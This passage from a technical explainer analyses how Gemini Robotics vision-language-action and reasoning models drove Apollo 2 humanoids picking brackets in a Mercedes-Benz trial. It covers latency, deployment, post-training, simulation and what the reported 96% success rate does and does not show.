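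| Movement commands | The VLA sends the arms and hands their next positions | Documented for the trial, except for the form of the commands |
| Progress check | The ER model checks on video that slot 2 holds a bracket | Tracking documented for the trial; use of video inferred from ER 2 |
| Next instruction | The ER model moves on to slot 3 or has the VLA try again | Inferred from version 1.5 and ER 2 |

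The least certain step is how the ER model gets items from the order list. ER 2 can use other software as a tool. A developer describes a function to the model, the model outputs text that calls the function, and ordinary software runs it. Developers connect VLAs to ER 2 this way, and could do the same with a plant's order system. An engineer could instead write a short conventional program that reads the list and gives the ER model one item at a time. That would be safer, because the program won't skip a line or confuse two part numbers.

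It is also unclear how much each instruction covered. The ER model may have sent one for each bracket, or one for a whole tray, since version 1.5 of the VLA could already divide a longer task into shorter segments. The ER model keeps track of the place in the list if it sends an instruction for each bracket, but the VLA has to identify the filled slots from the images if a single instruction covers the tray.

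When every pick succeeds, a simple program could do the ER model's job by sending an instruction, waiting for the hand to return and sending the next. The ER model becomes useful when a bracket falls or a bin runs empty. The press reports don't include a result for the VLA alone, so it is hard to tell how much the ER model contributed to the 96%.

### How a VLA turns images into movements

A VLA is usually a language model adapted to output movements. It works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input. In text, each token represents a word or part of a word. For images, a common method is to cut the picture into small squares and convert each square into a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 tokens.

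The model processes the tokens in many layers. In each layer, it updates every token with information from the others, so the tokens for "left bin" can be updated with information from the part of the picture that shows that bin. The resulting movement depends on both the scene and the instruction, so changing the instruction to "right bin" leads to a different movement even if the picture is the same.

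The output is a short sequence of targets for the joints, called an action chunk. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) describes the chunks from Gemini Robotics On-Device on a different humanoid, the Unitree G1. Each chunk covered the next 1.6 seconds and contained target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a speed and direction for the lower body. A separate whole-body controller converted these into commands for all the joints. The robot finished each chunk before the model planned another.

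Producing these numbers one at a time, as a language model produces words, would be slow. If each of Apollo 2's arms has seven joints, the arms and the two SharpaWave hands, which have 44 joints in total, need 58 targets per time step, or 2,900 for one second of movement at 50 steps a second. Many VLAs therefore have a separate component, often called an action head or action expert, that produces the whole chunk at once. It typically starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes.

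The repeated passes also take time. The standard version of π0.5, a VLA by the company Physical Intelligence, could compute 15 chunks a second. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) replaced its repeated passes with a single one, which raised the rate to 55.

Motors often need commands more frequently than the VLA provides them. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), a VLA produced a target every 40 milliseconds for an industrial arm whose controller ran every 8 milliseconds. Software divided each movement into five equal steps, so a one-degree turn of the elbow would become five turns of 0.2 degrees.

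### Keeping the arm moving while the model computes

The simplest way to run a VLA is to request a chunk, carry it out and request another. The arm then stands still during every request, which *IMLE-VLA* describes as "stop-and-go" motion. *vla.cpp* (2026), a study of software for running VLAs, gives a formula for the slowdown. If a chunk contains S actions at intervals of Δt seconds and each request takes L seconds, the average number of actions per second is roughly:

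S / (L + S × Δt)

The researchers tested this on a robot arm that picked up a cup. Each chunk had 25 actions at 20 a second, so it lasted 1.25 seconds. On the fastest of four set-ups, a request took 0.11 seconds and the arm averaged 17.7 actions a second. On the slowest, a request took 3.65 seconds and the average fell to 5.0. The formula gives slightly higher averages, 18.4 and 5.1, because it leaves out smaller delays. With the same model and the same movements, a pick that needs 100 actions would take under 6 seconds on the fastest set-up and 20 seconds on the slowest.

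The first Gemini Robotics VLA, in March 2025, dealt with this by combining a large, slow component with a small, fast one. The large one, called the backbone, was a compressed version of the ER model of the time and ran in the cloud. Developers cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The small one, a decoder on the robot's own computer, helped compensate for the remaining delay. The complete system took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an action chunk. Because each chunk contained several actions, the robot could still follow 50 commands a second.

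Sending 50 commands a second doesn't mean the robot could react 50 times a second. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) warns against confusing the frequency of the commands in a planned movement with the frequency of control. At 50 commands a second, each lasts 20 milliseconds, so a delay of 250 milliseconds covers 12.5 commands. The robot needs at least 13 commands queued to keep moving until the next chunk arrives, and all of them are based on an image that is already old. If a bracket slips just after the camera takes a picture, and the system finishes one request before starting the next, the correction could take half a second to arrive. With the 1.6-second chunks on the Unitree robot, it could take longer.

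*FASTER* (2026) uses the same calculation to decide how many actions a robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. For table tennis, the researchers used the minimum so the robot could react quickly. For less urgent tasks, they used all the valid actions in the chunk to make the motion smoother. Bracket picking seems closer to the less urgent tasks, since a bracket in a bin stays still until something touches it. Fast reactions matter mainly once the fingers make contact.

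Newer designs give the fast component its own view of the scene. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), it processes new images at every control step, while the backbone updates its interpretation less often. An action request took 26.7 milliseconds, compared with 73.9 when the backbone and the fast component had to run one after the other. If the robot needs a new plan every 50 milliseconds, the sequential version can't keep up, because it would need 148% of the graphics processor's time. In the faster design, however, the backbone's interpretation may be out of date, and success falls gradually as the updates become less frequent.

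*Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* proposes a larger difference in speed, with the backbone running 30 times a second and the action expert up to 480. Cameras are too slow for the higher rate, so the action expert would also use faster sensors. For example, it could use force readings from the fingers to detect when a bracket is starting to slip.

It is unclear whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 still has a backbone in the cloud and a decoder on the robot. DeepMind's product page and the press reports don't give the model's latency or control frequency, and the 2025 figures may be well out of date. The 20% to 30% speed gain reported at the launch is for completing tasks, and could come from shorter delays, quicker movements or fewer retries.

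### What each version of Gemini Robotics added

Parada (2025) explained in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* that the first version of Gemini Robotics was based on Gemini 2.0. When the next version came out, she told reporters at a briefing that earlier models had done well at "one instruction at a time" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Version 1.5, released in September 2025, could write out its reasoning before the robot moved. Parada gives the example of sorting laundry by colour. The VLA first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one. It then plans a step, such as picking up a red sweater, and finally a detailed motion, such as moving the sweater closer to make it easier to grasp. Generating this text takes time, and the reasoning would probably help more when two brackets are stuck together than on a routine pick.

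The same version could transfer skills between robot bodies. Tasks that the developers had trained only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on the first Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa. The technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), calls this Motion Transfer. This matters for factories because companies can record training data on many kinds of robot, including ones cheaper than a humanoid. But the announcement doesn't give success rates for the transferred tasks, and a skill that works in a demonstration may be far too unreliable for a production line.

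Before version 2, the models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table. Version 2, released in July 2026, added control of the legs, torso and hands with many joints. Humanoid.Guide reports that a single trained model controlled both Apollo 2, with two types of hand, and a pair of Franka arms with a simple gripper. ER 2 came out at the same time and could coordinate different robots, such as Apollo 2 and the Franka pair. A plant might use this to have a fixed arm pick the brackets while a humanoid carries the trays, but the trial reports don't mention such an arrangement.

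Version 2.5 followed in November with more skills and higher speed. 宋 mentions advanced tools, objects that change shape and fragile items, none of which is very relevant to picking up metal brackets. For this job, the most useful additions since 2025 were probably hand control and the extra speed. Whole-body control may have made no difference.

### The reasoning model

The press reports don't give the version of the ER model used in the plants. It was probably ER 2, but the companies could have begun with its predecessor, ER 1.6, if the trial started before ER 2 was released.

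Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes ER 2 as a vision-language model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google trained it on the Gemini 3.5 data plus data for embodied reasoning. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens of text, images, video and audio at once and outputs up to 64,000 tokens of text. Because it outputs only text, it can't move the robot's joints directly, and other software has to pass its instructions to the vision-language-action (VLA) model.

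The 128,000-token input limit could matter over a shift, because it would hold only about seven minutes of video if each second took 300 tokens. Parada says ER 2's tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A bracket station runs for hours, so a conventional program would probably need to record which cars already have their parts.

Google published two results for progress tracking. In the first test, ER 2 had to assign each frame of a video to one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the second, it had to find the frame in which an important event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error is harmless if the ER model only has to confirm that the hand has left the slot. But if the error made the robot wait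 an extra second after every bracket, a six-second pick like Pickalo's would take about 17% longer.

For the bracket job, telling a filled slot from an empty one matters more. Google reports that ER 2 was the most accurate of the models it compared at detecting success and failure. ER 2 uses video instead of still pictures, which helps it catch slips and misalignments as they happen. These tests covered many kinds of task, so the error rate for small metal parts in a tray could be much higher or lower.

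The model card also tells users to exercise discretion before using ER 2 in production or commercial settings. This suggests that the buyer should test the model on the actual job first, though it doesn't rule out using it at a bracket station.

### How mistakes pass between the models

Suppose the ER model skips a line in the list and instructs the VLA to pick an A bracket when the car needs a C. The VLA can find an A, grip it securely and put it in the slot, exactly as instructed. A video check would then show one bracket in the right place. If the ER model compares the result with its own instruction instead of the plant's list, it will record a success, and the wrong part will go to the line.

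A movement can also fail when the instruction is right. For example, a bracket may slip out behind the fingers, hidden from the camera. If the camera shows the hand reaching the slot and withdrawing, the ER model may record the bracket as delivered and move on, leaving the slot empty. SiliconANGLE reports that ER 2 can find the last step the robot completed correctly and continue from there, which saves time after a mistake. But if it misidentifies that step, the robot continues from the wrong place.

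False alarms can also cause bad slots, sometimes more than missed failures do. Suppose the VLA places 95 of 100 brackets correctly and the ER model detects four of the five failures. If all four retries work, one bad slot remains. But if the ER model also flags 2% of the good placements as failures, it will trigger about two unnecessary retries, each of which could put a second bracket in a full slot.

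The ER model's instructions can also leave out information the VLA needs. The ER model may have identified one bracket in the image, but an instruction such as "take the bracket with the longer arm" leaves the VLA to find it again. If the bin contains two similar variants, the VLA may choose the wrong one. Keeping each variant in its own bin would help, because "take a bracket from bin 3" is much less ambiguous. ER models can also mark an object's location in an image, but it is unclear whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 accepts that location as part of its instruction.

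The ER model's checks aren't fully independent of the VLA, because DeepMind builds both models on Gemini, and in the first version the VLA's backbone was a compressed ER model. A reflection that causes one model to misread an empty slot as full could cause the same error in the other. A scale under the tray would detect an empty slot or a double bracket without relying on either model, and a barcode scan could detect a wrong variant if the brackets had codes.

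To find the cause of a failure, engineers can replace one of the models. Google tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person teleoperating the robot. A skilled operator rarely misunderstands a simple instruction or fails to notice a dropped part, so most failures in the teleoperation test are probably ER 2's. The same experiment with brackets would show roughly how many failures came from planning and how many from movement. Press reports on the trial don't give this breakdown.

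Some failures may come from neither model. Chen and colleagues note that the same action chunk can have different physical results depending on delays, contact with objects and how closely the robot's controller follows the targets. For example, a finger that brushes the edge of the bin may end up a few millimetres from where the VLA sent it.

An ER model can also ask for help. A DeepMind benchmark tests, among other things, whether the model recognizes an impossible task and asks for a person when it is uncertain. At a bracket station, asking for help could prevent a wrong part from reaching the line, but each request would be an intervention and take up a worker's time.

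### Where the models ran

The press reports don't mention whether the models ran on the robot, on a server in the plant or in a Google data centre, and DeepMind's product page for version 2.5 doesn't make this clear. A mixture is plausible. Google offers ER 2 to developers as an online service, and the first VLA ran mostly in the cloud. DeepMind has a separate VLA for robots that must work without a network, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes as its most efficient. This hints that the full VLA normally needs more computing power than a robot carries, but special hardware in the plants could have provided it.

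The distance to the server matters because the network takes up part of the time available for each response. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a VLA on a cloud server that has to respond within 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and transferring the camera images takes another 6 to 18 with common robot software, or 1.5 to 3 with the camera makers' own software. This leaves between 2 and about 28 milliseconds for the network. A server in the plant makes this limit easier to meet, and *FASTER* used a server on a local network.

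The ER model can tolerate more delay. Google says ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, so a one-second response doesn't have to slow the work if it arrives before the hand is free.

The bracket job also tolerates a fair amount of delay, assuming that the bins and trays stand still. Fitting brackets to moving cars would be harder. If the cars are 6 metres apart and one passes every 60 seconds, the line moves 10 centimetres a second. During a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car would travel 2.5 centimetres, enough for the robot to miss a bolt hole unless its software predicted the movement.

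For the bracket task, a lost connection is a bigger problem than a short delay. A robot that depends on the cloud has to stop once it finishes the chunk of actions it has already received, which might last a second or two. During a five-minute outage at a takt time of one minute, five cars would need brackets. A reserve of filled trays could cover that, but every robot on the same connection would stop together, so the plant would need a reserve at each station or enough people to take over every station at once.

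Cloud models also raise practical questions for the carmaker. Pictures from inside the plant would leave the site, and a supplier could update a model without touching the robot. Even with a better model, the robot might grasp a particular bracket differently, so the carmaker would want to keep the old version until it had tested the new one on its own parts.

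## How the robot was trained for the factory

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a general model, and a model that can handle many household objects may still do badly with one carmaker's brackets. Engineers usually address this with post-training, further training on data from the particular job. Apptronik and DeepMind have published little about how they did this for Mercedes-Benz, but the usual method is well known and DeepMind has described some of its own tools.

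### From a general model to one job

Post-training often starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with a headset and hand-tracking gloves. The operator uses the robot to take a variant C bracket from the bin and put it in the right slot, while a computer records the instruction, the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. A 12-second pick recorded 50 times a second gives 600 data points, each pairing a view of the scene with the operator's next movement.

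Training then adjusts the model until its movements resemble the operator's. In the simplest version, the computer tries to make this average as small as possible, where N is the number of recorded moments:

(1/N) × Σ (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

If the operator bent the elbow to 40 degrees and the model predicts 43, the error is 3 and its square is 9. The squares of three one-degree errors add up to only 3, so training penalizes one large error more heavily than several small ones with the same total.

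Training a model to minimize squared error can make it average different movements that would each work. Suppose two brackets lie side by side, and the operators took the left one in half of the demonstrations and the right one in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between them, where the hand would close on nothing. This is one reason many VLAs start from random numbers and refine them into a movement. Different starting numbers can lead to either bracket, so the model doesn't have to predict a point between them.

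Parada wrote in July 2026 that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, DeepMind's smaller VLA, could adapt to a new two-armed robot with only a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. This worked on three robots with very different shapes, sensors and joints. At 12 seconds each, 200 bracket picks would take 40 minutes, or a little over three hours if the operator needed a minute for each pick, including resetting the scene.

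Getting a new robot to do a task at all is much easier than getting it to do the task reliably on a production line. If two brackets hook together in one pick out of 100, then 200 demonstrations would contain about two examples, and the robot would probably need many more to learn to separate them.

Skilled operators also make few mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. In 200 demonstrations, an operator who drops one bracket in 50 will recover from a drop about four times. The robot will probably drop brackets more often, and each drop puts it in a situation it has few examples of. It may then make a second mistake, which takes it even further from its training data.

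Engineers often improve a robot by letting it try the job and having a person take over when a pick starts to go wrong. The recording of the correction then serves as a new demonstration for a situation the robot handles badly. After more training, the engineers test the robot on bins and bracket arrangements that they kept out of the training data, and repeat the process for the failures that remain. The robot can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for each result instead of an example to copy. Neither company has publicly linked either of these methods to the bracket job.

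The post-training probably focused more on the brackets and bins than on the robot's body, since the previous model could already control Apollo 2 and its hands.

### Robot Park

Robot Park, Apptronik's site in Austin, covers 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres). Wojciechowska (2026), in *Rewolucja AI. Apptronik otwiera "Robot Park" dla humanoidalnego Apollo 2*, describes it as a training facility and data-collection centre. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Apptronik открыла Robot Park в Остине и представила Apollo 2*, reports that the project includes a fleet of Apollo 2 robots and that DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models train on industrial and logistics data. Haberler (2026), in *İnsansı robotlar "robot okullarında" gerçek iş yaşamına hazırlanıyor*, adds retail to the work the robots train for there.

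Data from Robot Park in Austin is especially useful because it comes from the same kind of robot that worked in the plants. DeepMind can transfer skills from other robots, but few of them have hands with 22 separately controllable joints, and the robot can't learn where to put its other three fingers from a demonstration with a two-finger gripper. The data may also slightly improve the robots of Apptronik's competitors Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, which also have access to Gemini Robotics 2.5, unless Apptronik's agreement with DeepMind prevents this.

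There is no direct evidence that the Mercedes-Benz robots trained at Robot Park, but it seems likely. Apptronik opened the site in early July 2026, shortly before or during the probable period of the trial. A copy of the bracket station would be cheap to build there, since it would need only a few bins, some trays and a box of brackets from Mercedes-Benz. DeepMind could also have built a copy in its own laboratory, or Mercedes-Benz could have provided space in a plant away from the production line.

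### A few weeks of post-training

The best public evidence about training for the factory is still Cardenas's remark that a few weeks of post-training markedly improved performance, and that performance dropped little on the real line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) also reports this remark, again without figures.

"Markedly" could describe an improvement from a starting success rate of either 20% or 90%. If the general model succeeded 90% of the time before it had any bracket data, most of the skill came from the general training, and the next job might need little preparation. If it succeeded only 20% of the time, most of the skill came from the bracket data, and Apptronik might have to repeat much of the effort for each new job.

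"A few weeks" could also mean very different amounts of work. One operator could record 200 demonstrations in an afternoon, leaving the rest of the time for computing and tests. Five operators who each recorded one demonstration a minute, six hours a day for 15 working days, would produce 27,000. Needing only 200 demonstrations would be an impressive result for a general model. A model that needed 27,000 would still be useful, but collecting them would be a substantial project for one kind of part.

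A carmaker would need to know which it was, because a plant has many such jobs. The company division behind the mirror station described earlier had about 20 kit preparation processes. At three weeks each, one team would need about 60 weeks to train robots for all of them in turn. Training for later jobs might go faster, since the model could reuse much of what it learned from the first. But car models change, and a new bracket might need new demonstrations.

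It would also help to know whether the robots needed separate training for Sindelfingen and Kecskemét. Success at both plants would be decent evidence that the skill transfers to a different building, lighting and bins if Apptronik trained the model only once, but much weaker evidence if a team spent weeks adjusting it at each site.

### Practice in simulated copies

Google also used simulation to produce training data. According to 智东西, Gemini 4 Argon, a version of Google's general Gemini 4 model, was important in developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon uses pictures of a real scene to build a digital twin, a simulated copy with realistic physics. It then generates thousands of different practice runs, which, combined with real demonstrations, help the robot adapt faster to new places and objects.

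*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows how this works with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. Spot had to throw soda cans into a pedal bin. Argon built a copy of the bin, including its moving parts, in the physics simulator MuJoCo and practised balancing Spot on three legs there. The real robot then picked up a can, stepped on the pedal and dropped the can into the open bin.

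Argon can build such copies from a robot's camera feed, first-person video or even a sketch on paper. For a bracket station, it would have to reproduce the shape and weight of each bracket variant, the bin, the tray, and the friction between metal and fingertips. The shapes should be easy to reproduce because a carmaker already has computer models of its parts.

Once the copy exists, software can vary it. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a similar method that turns one real task into thousands of variations by changing the appearance of the scene, the arrangement of the objects, the clutter, the physics, the robot's starting position and the camera's viewpoint. For the brackets, 10 arrangements of the pile, 5 kinds of lighting, 5 levels of friction and 4 camera positions would give 1,000 combinations.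 An operator recording one pick a minute would need more than two working days to record that many, and couldn't change the friction of the metal at will.

Argon also helps find out why a robot failed. 智东西 reports that it analyses videos of the robot at work, infers the likely cause and tests improvements in simulation and on real robots. Rao says Argon also labels recordings and estimates how far the task had progressed at each moment. If progress rises steadily and then drops eight seconds into a pick, the engineers know which part of the recording to check. They might find that the hand gripped the bracket too close to one end, so it twisted out when the robot lifted it.

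These labels could save a lot of time, because at 96% success, 1,000 picks contain about 40 failures, and someone would otherwise have to find and watch each one. But a video may not show the real cause. A bracket that slips because of a thin film of oil looks much like one that slips because of a poor grasp. If Argon attributes the slip to the grasp, and its simulated copy also lacks the oil, a better grasp may solve the problem in simulation but change little in the plant. The test on a real robot catches such a mistake.

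DeepMind used Argon for Gemini Robotics 2.5 in general, but that doesn't establish that Argon built a copy of the Mercedes-Benz station or diagnosed failures there. A few thousand real picks in Austin might have been enough to train the robot for the factory.

### Why simulated practice can fail on the real line

A robot can become very good at a simulated task and then do badly at the real one. In *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning*, Dai, Wong and colleagues (2024) attribute this to differences between the simulation and the real world in semantics and physics, or roughly, what the scene contains and how its objects behave. A close digital twin reduces these differences, but the researchers noted that twins were expensive to make. Argon could make them less expensive, since people no longer have to build each one by hand.

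Friction is one physical property that can differ between the simulation and the plant. A robot that practised only with dry brackets could learn to grasp them 30 degrees off the ideal angle. That grasp could succeed every time in simulation but fail on oily brackets in the plant, where the limit might be 11 degrees. Varying the friction during practice would teach the robot safer grasps, although it might then skip some brackets it could have picked up.

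Tangled brackets are probably harder to simulate. Whether two separate when the robot lifts one depends on small details, such as the exact bend of a flange or a burr on the edge of a hole, and an ideal computer model of the part leaves out the burr. Camera images of shiny metal are also hard to simulate, because a simulated image may lack the reflections that cause false bumps in a real depth image.

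*RobotArena ∞* (2025) measured how well VLAs cope with changes of scene. The researchers tested four models from independent laboratories in 100 simulated environments and hundreds of altered versions of them, and collected more than 7,000 judgements about which of two models did better. The models did worse in environments unlike those in their training data, and also when the researchers changed only part of an environment. The study concludes that current VLAs specialize in the surroundings they trained on and are not yet generalists.

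The study dates from October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Its tests took place in simulation, so they measure the effect of a new or altered scene, but not the full effect of moving from practice to a real factory. Still, the results are a reason to ask how similar the practice station was to the line at Mercedes-Benz.

A small drop in performance at the plant would be a strong result if the robots had practised in a generic set-up, because it would show that the model worked well in an unfamiliar place. If Apptronik had instead copied the station closely, with the same bins, trays, brackets and lamps, a small drop would be expected, and another carmaker would learn much less from it. A close copy seems more likely, since it would have been the sensible engineering choice.

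### The laboratory tests

In DeepMind's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline model, depending on the type of task, and speed by 20% to 30%. At that rate, a task that used to take 10 seconds would take about 8. 智东西 gives results for seven of the tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
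| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Unhooking a mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large improvements. Five of the seven tasks went from never working to working at least 40% of the time.

The seven gains don't fit the overall range very well, however. 智东西 describes the range of 30% to 100% as relative, but the mug result rose by about 159% and the tongs result by 1,900%. A rise from zero can't be expressed as a relative gain. DeepMind may have picked tasks with unusually large gains as its examples. Alternatively, the range may refer to percentage points, in which case all seven gains would fall inside it, from 40 points for the trousers to 95 for the pastries. Starting from a success rate of 50%,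 a relative gain of 30% leads to 65%, while a gain of 30 points leads to 80%.

In July, the month of its launch, Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task with Apollo and SharpaWave hands, according to Humanoid.Guide, but the baseline in the November comparison scored 0%. The two tests may have used different robots, brushes or criteria, or the baseline may not have been the July version. The new model may also have seen demonstrations of these particular tasks when the old one hadn't. In that case, part of the gain would come from the additional data, and a plant could have got some of that improvement by post-training the older model.

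### A prepared task and an unprepared one

In the laboratory, the same model's success rate ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the task, with an average of about 70% across the seven tasks. The 96% from Mercedes-Benz is near the top of that range, which makes sense for a job that the partners had chosen and prepared for. A bracket keeps its shape, unlike a pair of trousers, and the robot picks up the same few variants over and over.

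The earlier model's results show how much can change even within simple handling. Humanoid.Guide gives these figures for Gemini Robotics 2:

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
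| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Kitting of various tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Tool kitting is the closest of these tests to the bracket job. The robot failed at it 21.1% of the time, about five times as often as Apollo 2 failed at Mercedes-Benz. The newer model may account for some of the difference, and a few weeks of practice with the right parts could easily account for the rest. The robots, hands and objects also differed, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

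The light bulb results are perhaps the clearest evidence that a robot's success on one task may not carry over to a similar one. With the same robot, the same hands and a similar object, success fell from 92% to 36% when the robot had to screw the bulb in, which is harder because the thread has to line up first. At a bracket station, the equivalent might be switching from a tray with wide slots to one with tight slots.

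At least with the Inspire hands, the robot was much less successful at picking things up from the floor than from a table or shelf. Its success rate might therefore drop sharply if a plant moved its bracket bins from a bench to a pallet on the floor, even with the same brackets and order list. More training could probably fix much of this, since Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved quickly on other tasks.

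The same goes for the rest of a picker's work, such as handling packaging. Plastic bags and cardboard flaps bend and crumple, so the trousers and cardigan results may be a better guide to those jobs than the bracket result. Success rates of 40% and 62% would be far too low for a production line, though the earlier model scored 0% on both. If Apptronik wants Apollo 2 to take over a whole station, it will probably have to collect demonstrations and run tests for each job separately.

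## What the 96% success rate does and does not show

宋 and 凤凰网 give a 96% success rate for the bracket task, but press reports on the Mercedes-Benz trial don't define a success or an attempt. An attempt could mean a single bracket or a whole tray. 智东西 quotes a reader who took the figure to be the accuracy for individual parts and thought the remaining 4% was what mattered on an assembly line.

### One bracket or a whole tray

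If each bracket succeeds 96% of the time, the chance that all ten brackets in a tray are right is:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

If 96% is the success rate for individual brackets, about a third of ten-bracket trays would contain at least one mistake, and only 44% of twenty-bracket trays would be completely right. But if the companies counted ten-bracket trays, and 96% of those were right, each bracket succeeded about 99.6% of the time, which is one failure in roughly 245 brackets instead of one in 25.

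The figure could also refer to single grasps. A robot that misses a bracket, detects the miss and tries again has one failed grasp but still delivers the bracket. The table shows what each reading implies. For grasps, it assumes the robot detects every miss and gets one more try.

| If 96% is the rate for... | One bracket | Ten-bracket tray | Twenty-bracket tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket | 96% | 66% | 44% |
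| One grasp, with one retry | 99.8% | 98% | 97% |
| One ten-bracket tray | 99.6% | 96% | 92% |
| One twenty-bracket tray | 99.8% | 98% | 96% |

Perhaps the most natural reading of the 96% success rate is that it counts individual brackets, because each pick has a clear beginning and end. But DeepMind's laboratory tests scored whole jobs, such as folding a pair of trousers, and the equivalent at a bracket station would be a full tray.

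These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors often come in groups. Suppose a robot fills 100 ten-bracket trays and gets 40 of the 1,000 brackets wrong. If the 40 mistakes fall in 40 different trays, 60% of the trays are right. If the robot instead loses its place in the list and fills four trays entirely wrong, 96% of the trays are right. The success rate per bracket is 96% in both cases, and independent errors would give a result close to the first.

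The success rate also depends on what counted as a success. Under a lenient criterion, a bracket would count once it had left the bin, and under a strict one, only if the right variant lay in the right slot. If 96% of brackets left the bin and 98% of those reached the right slot, the rate for the complete job would be 94%.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The number of attempts has not been published. It could be as low as 23, since 22 successes out of 23 round to 96%. A trial at two plants probably involved many more, but it still matters whether there were a hundred attempts or several thousand.

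A small trial can give a flattering or a harsh result by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The method behind a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For success rates close to 100%, a good choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

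Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 96 successes in 100 attempts, the top of the fraction is 0.979 ± 0.043 and the bottom is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 90% to 98%. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attempts. Its last column converts each interval into failures per eight-hour shift, assuming one pick a minute (480 picks).

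| Successes | 95% interval | Failures in 480 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 80–99% | 3 to 94 |
| 96 of 100 | 90–98% | 8 to 47 |
| 960 of 1,000 | 95–97% | 14 to 26 |
| 9,600 of 10,000 | 95.6–96.4% | 17 to 21 |

If the companies counted 100 picks, the true failure rate could be anywhere from one an hour to one every ten minutes. Counting 1,000 picks would narrow that range enough for a plant to plan around it.

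The interval accounts only for random variation, and it also assumes independent attempts under constant conditions. If most of the failures came from one nearly empty bin, 1,000 picks would provide less information than the formula implies. A narrow interval also doesn't make up for unusual test conditions, since even 10,000 picks from full bins would show very little about picking from nearly empty ones.

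A combined success rate can also hide a difference between the plants. If the robots made 900 picks at one plant with 97% success and 100 at the other with 87%, the overall rate would be 96%. The separate rates would be more useful to a carmaker considering the robots for a third plant, since the gap would suggest that moving to a new building was harder than the overall rate implied.

The choice of reporting period could also affect the figure. A robot with a true success rate of 94% that makes 100 attempts a week has about a 28% chance of reaching at least 96% in any given week. Over five weeks, it has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once, so a company that published only its best week would probably be able to report 96%. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a start date, an end date and a total number of attempts would rule it out.

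### Nineteen failures a shift

If 96% is the rate per bracket, a shift of 480 picks would have about 19 failures, or one every 25 minutes. The number would vary by chance from shift to shift, from roughly 11 to 28. About 9% of hours would pass without a failure. If the 96% refers to ten-bracket trays, the same shift would have 48 attempts and about two failed trays.

A plant would find 19 failures a shift hard to accept if a person had to step in each time. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, O'Shei (2026) argues that production managers care more about a robot's repeatability at one station than about how many skills it has. He says they need thousands of consecutive cycles without a manual reset or an error the robot can't handle. At a 96% success rate, a robot that can't recover from failures has practically no chance of completing even 1,000 picks in a row. To have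 an even chance, it could fail only about once in 1,440 picks.

A robot that drops a bracket back into the bin can take another, and a reserve of filled trays would cover the delay, so O'Shei goes too far when he writes that a dropped bracket stops the station and holds up the whole line. His standard of errors the robot can't handle is more useful, because it separates a fumble that delays the robot by a few seconds from one that requires a person. The 96% success rate doesn't separate the two, at least in the press reports.

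### Retries and silent errors

One retry would remove most failures if it had the same 96% chance as the first attempt. The robot would then fail only when both attempts failed:

1 − 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9984

At a 99.84% success rate, the robot would average less than one failure per shift, and its chance of completing 1,000 picks in a row would rise to about 20%. The retries would add only about 19 picks to the shift's 480.

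A retry is often less likely to succeed than the first attempt because whatever caused the failure is still there. For example, the bracket may still be oily or wedged in a corner. If only half of the retries worked, the overall success rate would be 98%, which leaves almost ten failures a shift. The robot could do better by picking a different bracket of the same variant or by stirring the pile before retrying.

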